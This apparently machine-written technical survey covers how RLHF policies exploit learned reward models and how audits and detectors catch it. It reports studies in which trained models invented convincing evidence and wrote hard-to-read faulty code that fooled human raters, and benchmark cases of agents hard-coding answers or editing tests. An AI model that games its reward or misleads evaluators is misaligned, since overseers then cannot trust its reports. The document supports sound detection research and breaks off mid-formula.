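# Detecting reward model exploitation in RLHF, and whether audits keep training aligned with human preferences

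## How a policy comes to exploit a learned reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers apply it after pretraining, when the model learns to predict large amounts of text. People compare the model's responses, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get the highest score it can from the reward model. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. Developers still use RLHF, but Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that training after pretraining now also uses rewards that a program can verify.

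The reward model learns to imitate human judgement from a limited sample of people's choices, so it makes mistakes. Training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Scores can therefore climb steadily while people come to like the responses less. Developers see the scores at every step of training but see human opinion only when they pay people to give it, so they need ways to detect when the two diverge.

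### From comparisons to a trained policy

In RLHF, the policy π is the language model being trained. It assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x.

Training starts with comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Every pair of responses in a ranking gives one comparison, so ranking nine responses gives 36.

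The next step turns these choices into a number. The developers take a language model, remove its final layer and put in one that outputs a single score r(x, y). This is the reward model. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split among the people choosing. A lead of 1 predicts that 73% choose the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to minimise

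loss = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the response that the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. A correct lead of 3 costs about 0.05, and a lead of 3 for the wrong response costs about 3.05. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary (Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written answers averaged zero) and a score of, say, 2.1 reveals nothing about quality on its own.

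The resulting reward models predicted a contractor's choices about as well as a second contractor would. They were right 72.4% of the time for contractors whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the time for other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

People then drop out of the loop. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards whatever scored well. The standard objective is

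maximise: average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting policy and λ (β in most papers) is a weight that the developers choose. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the trained policy's own responses. It measures how far the policy has moved from π₀, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the trained policy's typical response is 2.7 times as probable as it was at the start, the policy has moved by about 1 nat.

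*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) says the KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2019) had earlier found that policies that diverged further from the starting model, as measured by KL, earned more reward but wrote less natural text.

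### Why maximisation finds the errors

The objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, restate:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

Suppose the score r is the sum of a true value u and an error e. The factor exp(r/λ) is then exp(u/λ) · exp(e/λ), so a positive error raises a response's probability under the optimal policy as much as an equal increase in true value would. With λ = 0.1, scoring a response 0.5 too high multiplies its probability relative to an equally good, correctly scored response by exp(5), or about 148. Errors that cancelled out over the starting policy's responses no longer cancel over the trained policy's, because training has shifted probability towards responses whose scores are too high.

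That alone would only make progress slower than it looks. In the simplest case, the score equals true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1 point above average in true value. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but raising the score still raises true value. True value falls only if the errors get worse as the policy changes, and they do, because the policy ends up writing responses unlike any that people compared. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the comparison data, a reward model may keep adding points for length well past the point where readers stop benefiting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives unfamiliar responses as one of two prevailing explanations, the other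 being that the reward model learned spurious correlations in the first place.

Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human labellers. They trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences. The most heavily optimised summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a job hunt and a wish to take up gymnastics all follow the same template, with triple question marks, swearing, the word "stubbornly" and a closing plea of "pls" or "pls halp".

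### Exploitation and its neighbours

Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for true preference. True preference is what the people concerned would judge better if they judged well, and nobody observes it directly. Exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward through features that people do not value. Over-optimisation means training past the point where further gains in proxy reward make the policy worse by true preference. A policy can exploit the reward model without being over-optimised. For example, it may pad its answers but still improve overall because it has also become more accurate.

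Exploitation is different from ordinary error in a reward model. Every reward model misranks some pairs, and a test on held-out comparisons measures how many. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the difficulty begins after estimation, since a reward model that closely fits the observed preferences may still be a bad thing to maximise. Exploitation is also different from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas, as Lambert points out, an over-optimised policy has become better at earning proxy reward on new prompts too.

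Exploiting a learned reward model also differs somewhat from gaming a test suite. A coding model that hard-codes the expected outputs of its unit tests earns reward it does not deserve, but the tests are a fixed program with a known purpose, and a programmer who reads the code can usually tell that the solution is fake. No such specification exists for a good summary or a helpful answer, so the final authority is human judgement, which is expensive to collect, and people often disagree.

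### The founding measurement

Tracing the divergence point by point with human labels would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human labellers. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, as the truth, which leaves open how well such a model represents people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score, scaled so that the starting policy averaged zero and one unit was one standard deviation.

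They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly with no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone: the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. Picking the best of n still defines a new policy, and its KL divergence follows from a short calculation. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. For a single draw u is uniform. For the best of n draws its density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, and since log u averages −1/n there,

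KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are positive and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the rate of improvement early in optimisation, and β governs how fast that improvement erodes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar responses. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve still fit, and a successful prediction like this is much more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

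Both curves rise and then fall, and calculus gives the turning points. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β). The gain there is α²/(4β), and all of it has gone by d = α/β, twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). Substituting back gives a gain of β·e^(α/β − 1). This gain disappears at d = e^(α/β), which is e times the distance of the peak and about 7.4 times its KL divergence. (The second curve cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues note.)

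To illustrate the best-of-n curve, let α = 1 and β = 0.2, and suppose that the proxy gain equals d. This is a simplification, since Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores were roughly linear in d but curved enough that they could not fit them well.

| d | KL (nats) | n | Gold gain | Proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 3.2 | 10 | 60,000 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
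| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 5.0 |

Someone who saw only the proxy gains in the last column would conclude that every increase in n had improved the responses, and would choose the largest n available. At d = 4 they would report four times the gain of best-of-6, although the responses would be no better. The proxy's trend does not change at d = 2.5, where the real gain peaks.

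The column for n also shows that best-of-n is fairly safe in practice, at least with these constants. Nobody draws 24 million responses to a prompt, and at 60,000 the policy has lost only 7% of its peak gain. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas best-of-n's grows with log n.

The values of n depend on the KL formula, which Beirami and colleagues proved is only an upper bound. If a policy has just two possible responses, equally likely, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, for any n. The formula is nearly exact when every possible response is very improbable, as with a paragraph of free text, but it can greatly overstate how far the policy has moved when responses are one-word answers.

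The gold score also rises and then falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt, it can fall and recover. Gao and colleagues print the responses that a small proxy selected for a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and the highest gold score of all, 0.55.

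Several of the other results bear on anyone trying to detect the turn:

- Larger proxies eroded more slowly. For reinforcement learning one value of α served for all proxy sizes, and only β changed.
- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not help, while four times as much fresh data did.
- A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold.
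- Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL value that is dangerous for one method may be harmless for the other.
- A KL penalty acted like stopping early. It did not raise the gold score available at a given KL divergence, though the researchers suspected that this result depended on their settings.

### What later work has confirmed and revised

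Rafailov and colleagues found that performance also rises and then falls with KL divergence in direct alignment methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train the policy on human comparisons with no separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with three such methods at seven penalty strengths, and used GPT-4's verdicts on summaries in place of a gold score. All three methods showed the pattern, and many of the loosely constrained runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The curve d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the results are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the logarithmic term. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes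 the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they prove that in a simplified model the true gain cannot exceed

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

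where s is the standard deviation of true reward and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second term is easy to follow. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the labels carry no information about any others, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies only about s·√(2 log N) above the mean. It follows that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Anything beyond that buys proxy reward and risks over-optimisation.

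Aouad and colleagues' experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and n up to 8,192. The best gold gain closely tracked √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99% of the variance, but so did log M, so the results show that growth was very slow but don't settle its exact form. For the two larger proxies, with noiseless labels, the tests favoured the square root. The researchers list human preferences and actual policy training among the things still to test.

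The effect of the KL penalty is less settled. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, but Gao and colleagues measured the opposite. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that tuning the penalty raised the gold score that PPO reached, and that correcting and retraining the reward model as the policy changed raised it further. The 2022 curve suggests that fresh data would help similarly. If k rounds of training each cover a distance d/k, with a new reward model every time and unchanged constants, the total gain is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd·log k more than the gain from a single round. Gao and colleagues extrapolated this from their curve but did not test it. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might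 not hold for models that could. This warning is more relevant to the models of 2026 than it was to a GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters.

### Measuring a detector

Detection means establishing that a policy is exploiting its reward model, or that over-optimisation has begun. A detector is any procedure that flags a response, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from one point in training) or a whole model as exploiting the reward model. Prevention means keeping the policy's outputs from getting worse by true human preference, which requires both successful detection and an effective remedy.

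Four metrics describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are exploits. Recall is the share of exploits that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of non-exploits that it flags. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen non-exploit. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

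When exploits are rare, a detector can have a high AUROC even though most of the responses it flags are not exploits. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses are exploits, and that a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 40 exploits and 95 other responses, so its precision is 30%. If half of the responses were exploits, its precision would be 89%, but its AUROC would be the same. Calculating recall, false positive rate, precision or AUROC also requires judging whether each response really was an exploit.

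## What counts as true preference when a detector is tested

Researchers test a detector by comparing its flags with an answer key, a set of labels marking which responses are exploits or which of two responses is really better. They use five kinds of key, each of which only estimates true preference and has its own errors.

| Answer key | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward model | The gap between proxy and gold scores at every checkpoint, cheaply | Its own departures from human judgement |
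| Paid raters | What people approve of when they read a response | Faults they cannot find in the time allowed |
| Language-model judge | Faults that a capable reader would notice, at scale | Mistakes it shares with the reward model |
| Task metrics, such as unit tests | Whether an answer is right | Any quality that the metric leaves out |
| Users' later satisfaction | Whether advice worked out | Consequences that users never learn about |

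The harm from a flawed key depends on whether its errors are related to the reward model's. Suppose that a response has true value u, that the reward model scores it u + e, and that the key scores it u + η. An auditor sees only the difference, e − η, and its variance is

Var(e) + Var(η) − 2·Cov(e, η)

If the two errors are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and the key's noise makes the reward model look worse than it is. The reward model looks better than it is when the errors are correlated strongly enough that 2·Cov(e, η) exceeds Var(η). For example, if the reward model and the key both overrate a padded answer by the same amount, the difference between them is zero and the test doesn't detect the exploit.

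Adding more scorers does not solve this. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that adding any amount to a response's true value and subtracting the same amount from every scorer's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the scorers share. Detecting a shared error requires an outside reference, preferably two that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a judge from outside the panel. Subtracting each reference's score from the panel's gives e − η₁ and e − η₂, where e is the panel's error and η₁ and η₂ are the references' errors. If the three errors are uncorrelated, the covariance of these differences is exactly Var(e).

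The condition is hard to meet. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examines contaminated references, meaning those that share the judges' errors. The usual method assumes one reference is clean, and if that reference is contaminated, the method can report a second contaminated reference as clean. Sunkavalli's alternative estimates the contamination and works in simulation. But both real panels Sunkavalli tried, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, failed the preliminary check on the new method's assumptions, so nobody has yet applied it validly to real data.

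### Models as answer keys

In an experiment like that of Gao and colleagues, the gold model's scores define true preference. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxies that learn from its labels will tend to overrate them too, and padding will count as real improvement. The experiment can show whether a detector detects a proxy diverging from its gold model, but not whether it would detect both of them diverging from human preferences.

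Language-model judges have a similar weakness. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports that these judges can favour a response for its position, length, formatting or resemblance to their own style. Reward models also overrate length and formatting, so a judge may approve responses that a detector should catch.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models make the same mistake. They had 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge claims whose truth was known. Two models both accept a false claim with probability

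p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With ρ = 0.36 the figure is 9.8%, and with ρ = 0.26 it is 8.2%.

Those two correlations are averages for models from the same family and from different families. Gorbett and colleagues measured them by using one kind of classifier to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. Choosing a judge from another family therefore helps less than hoped. The rate of shared mistakes was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and with a second kind of classifier the across-family rate was slightly higher. When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

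Some of these errors can be found without labels. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues counted the pairs on which both models contradicted themselves, which let them certify that at least 11% of the jointly accepted claims were false. The check misses pairs where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as pairs where both models are right.

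A stronger judge is not necessarily more independent of the model it judges, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors become more similar as their capability rises. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given that answer itself. It proposes calibrating each pair of model and judge against known answers. These studies used questions with right answers. Judgements of helpfulness or tone seem likely to share errors at least as much, but the studies did not test this.

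### Raters whom the policy has learned to persuade

RLHF can also make human raters, the obvious alternative, less reliable. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In question answering, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In programming, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python solutions to problems with about 34 unit tests each.

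They trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, one with a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments and the other with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot study, the raters had similarly written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

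Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question answering rated the answers, and ten engineering and computer science students rated the programs. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training. The first group had three minutes per question and could see the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

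| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Raters still used the full three minutes on questions after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model's faulty code had fewer helper functions, which made it harder to read, and could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness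 instead, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled raters far less often.

The raters' recall for wrong outputs fell from 70% to 52% on programs, and from 53% to 30% on questions with the general reward model. An audit that relied on their approval would have recorded an improvement in the policy. It would also have penalised a good detector, because every misleading answer that the detector flagged and the raters approved would have counted as a false alarm.

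Labels from deliberately planted misbehaviour did not show whether a detector would work on an RLHF-trained model. An earlier probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code after a trigger. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance.

The training half of this evidence has since weakened. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that the reward models scored arguments without seeing the passage, while the policy saw only its short opening portion. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. A policy can hardly learn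 to answer correctly without that information, which leaves only persuasiveness to reward.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the run with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it ended near 50%. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. However, when they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the proxy reward rose, so something else in the original setup must have contributed. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators cannot check everything either.

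Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Their criticism also concerns how the policy was trained, but the raters had the passage and still approved more wrong answers. So there is decent evidence that people working under a time limit can become much worse at judging a policy that has learned to persuade, but much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a policy. Auditors who use raters have reason to test them on responses from the trained policy where the correct answer is known, because raters who judged the starting policy well may not judge the trained one well.

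### Outcomes as answer keys

Wen and colleagues could measure the raters' mistakes only because they had task metrics to compare the ratings with. A confident explanation cannot change the result of a unit test. But a program can pass every test and still be unreadable, and no such test exists for whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Metrics may also depend indirectly on human judgment, since the correct answers about the passages came from three to five readers working without a time limit.

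User satisfaction measured later captures some of what metrics leave out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants from the same 8-billion-parameter model. One learned from a simulated user's ratings right after the conversation, and the other from ratings made after the simulated user had seen how the purchase turned out. Two hundred people then tested the assistants. They shopped for products with hidden features, rated the assistant, learned whether their purchase met the requirements, and rated the assistant again.

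The first ratings were almost the same, 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. The second ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Buyers regretted their purchase 64% of the time with the first assistant and 23% with the second. Liang and colleagues also scored each decision, giving −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The averages were −0.16 and 0.43. For the first assistant, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with this score, so they would have been useless as an answer key. (The thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 were immediate ratings too.)

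The experimenters told the buyers how things had turned out. In ordinary life, someone who follows bad advice may never find out that a better option existed. Even in this study, people who didn't buy anything received no new information before their second rating.

### A benchmark with several keys at once

Detector benchmarks often take their labels from several of these sources. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined parts of eleven public datasets (92,761 rows) into one benchmark for detecting reward hacking. They gave six off-the-shelf language models 5,021 items from six of the datasets and asked for the probability that each response was reward hacking. Qwen 3.5 Flash did best, with a pooled AUROC of 0.962, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 0.960. GPT-5 Nano came last with 0.817 and flagged 35% of the clean responses.

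Two of the datasets, MALT and TRACE, contain long records of agents using tools over many turns. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two datasets than on the rest. Quan and colleagues see this as a gap in monitoring for deployed agents, and it may be, but the difference could also come from how the labels were verified. According to their inventory, a language model verified the labels of 2,146 items (43%), people verified 936 (19%), a fixed rule settled 334 (7%), and 1,605 (32%) had no verification. The 936 items that people verified are exactly those from MALT and TRACE. Language-model detectors may agree more readily with labels that other language models checked. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that verification varies with length, task and tool use, so their comparison cannot separate these explanations.

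Very little of the benchmark concerns learned reward models. About 55% of the 5,021 items involve task cheating, such as hard-coding expected answers, editing tests, replacing the grading code or hiding how a result came about. The other 45% concern style, such as padding a text or filling a recommendation letter with superlatives, which is closer to how a policy exploits a learned reward model. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 produced these examples because they were prompted to. As Quan and colleagues describe them, none of the six datasets follows a policy as it over-optimises a reward model trained on human comparisons. An AUROC of 0.962 is therefore good evidence that a detector can recognise cheating in a transcript, but only indirect evidence that it can detect over-optimisation in RLHF.

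Ulurmak and Kurban warn against this kind of extrapolation. They distinguish exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the execution environment and neglecting qualities that nobody measures, and write that these "should not be pooled into one rate". Another experiment by Quan and colleagues supports their warning. They trained a small model on the open-ended items, and it reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new open-ended items. On multiple-choice questions, many of them about sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts), it scored 0.445, slightly worse than guessing.

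### When exploits are rare

About half of the items in RH-Detect are exploits. In a real training run the share could be far lower, which would reduce a detector's precision. If 1% of 10,000 responses are exploits, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 90 of the 100 exploits and 495 of the 9,900 other responses. Its precision is then 90/585, or about 15%.

The best detectors in the benchmark would also lose much of their precision if exploits were rare. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a false positive rate of 2.2%, and its accuracy implies a recall of about 89%. That gives a precision of about 98% on the benchmark, but with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be only 29% if 1% of responses were exploits.

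Errors in the answer key also matter more when exploits are rare. If the key catches 90% of exploits and wrongly marks 2% of clean responses, it would label 288 of the same 10,000 responses as exploits, and 198 of those labels would be wrong. A perfect detector would flag the 100 real exploits but match only 90 of the 288 labels, so its measured recall would be 31%. To test detectors on rare exploits, researchers need a key whose false positive rate is well below the rate of exploitation.

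## Testing the reward model with held-out pairs and controlled edits

The most common audit of a reward model happens before any policy trains against it. Developers set aside some of the human comparisons, then count how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. This held-out accuracy is easy to measure because the labels already exist. Low accuracy is a good reason to reject a reward model, but high accuracy is much weaker evidence that the model will work in training, because the test pairs come from policies that existed when people made the comparisons, and training produces a policy that writes different responses.

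### How rare errors become common

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on how much this can matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, they compare a policy's average proxy reward with its average true reward, and prove that the gap is at most

C · √(mean squared error on the comparison data)

The coverage coefficient C measures how far the policy has moved away from the comparison data. Each response has a ratio, which is its probability under the policy divided by its probability in the comparison data. C is the root mean square of these ratios over the comparison data, and it equals 1 if the probabilities are the same.

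Suppose that one response in 1,000 in the comparison data uses a trick, and that the reward model scores these responses 1 when they deserve 0 but scores all others correctly. Only about 2 pairs in 1,000 contain the trick, so it can lower held-out accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose that training raises the trick's share to half of all responses. C becomes √(0.5²/0.001 + 0.5²/0.999), or about 15.8. The root mean squared error is 0.032, and multiplying it by C gives a bound of 0.50. The actual gap is also 0.50, so in this case it is about as large as the bound allows.

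C grows quickly with KL divergence. It is at least e^(KL/2), so it is at least 20 for a policy 6 nats away from the comparison data and at least 148 for one 10 nats away. At 10 nats, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound guarantees nothing unless the reward model's root-mean-square error is below 0.007. Many reward models presumably do better than the worst case, but we can't tell which ones from their accuracy on the old pairs.

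Collecting more comparisons of the same kind only partly helps. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that regret, meaning how far the trained policy falls short of one trained on true reward, depends on the reward model's error on the labelled responses and on how well those responses cover the ones the trained policy produces. More labels reduce the error, but the coverage factor, which grows as coverage worsens, can be arbitrarily large. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same problem as statistical inconsistency, because a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses may not approach the right parameters for the updated policy, however much data it has.

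Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. Scoring a bad response 0.01 above a better one lowers accuracy as much as scoring it 0.5 above, although the larger error shifts far more probability towards the bad response during training.

### Benchmark scores and results after training

Public benchmarks run the same test on shared sets of responses, so developers can compare reward models before choosing one. The first was RewardBench, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF.

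*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25% on these. Malik and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores predicted how useful a reward model would be.

Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-n results well. When 113 reward models chose among 16 responses from the same 8-billion-parameter policy, on questions from seven other benchmarks, the correlation between their RewardBench 2 scores and the results was 0.87. The scores predicted PPO results much less well. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised it to roughly the same level, close to the 60.3 that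 DPO reached. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of language models or were trained on different prompts, so some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores didn't improve the policy at all.

The coverage coefficient, C, suggests why best-of-n and PPO differ. Best-of-n has a C of n/√(2n − 1) relative to the policy's own responses, which is about 2.9 for n = 16. Best-of-16 can therefore magnify the reward model's typical error on those responses at most about threefold, while PPO has no such limit.

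Even the PPO results understate the problem, because Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint from each set-up. This is a sensible way to compare reward models, but it leaves out the later part of a run, where over-optimisation would appear. Two reward models can produce equally good best checkpoints even if one policy is much worse than the other by the end of training.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out reasons before choosing a response. The two had nearly equal benchmark scores, and each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The proxy reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other collapsed.

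| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choice, wrong reason: HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Right choice, wrong reason: RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Right choice, wrong reason: PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |
| Policy trained against it | kept improving | collapsed |

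The middle rows give the share of choices that the reward model got right for bad reasons. In one example, someone says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model picks the kinder of two replies because it has bullet points. A policy trained on this reward model could learn to write bullet points and leave out kindness.

Two reward models are a small sample, and the reasons a language model writes may not be what determined its choice. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the other reasons matched them. Still, another result from Lai and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they trained Qwen3-14B further and rewarded it for correct choices alone, its HelpSteer3 accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct choices with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only if the reasons were also right, accuracy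 reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a milder case, in which a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score largely by writing longer answers. Length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Overall, RewardBench scores tracked reward model quality, but a reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not reliably produce a better policy.

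Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small policies against 13 reward models, with three runs for each combination, and used another reward model as the gold standard. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

Part of the explanation is that some errors do no harm. In the simplest version of their theory, with a single prompt and responses that share no features, the training pressure on a response y is

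π(y) · (r(y) − V)

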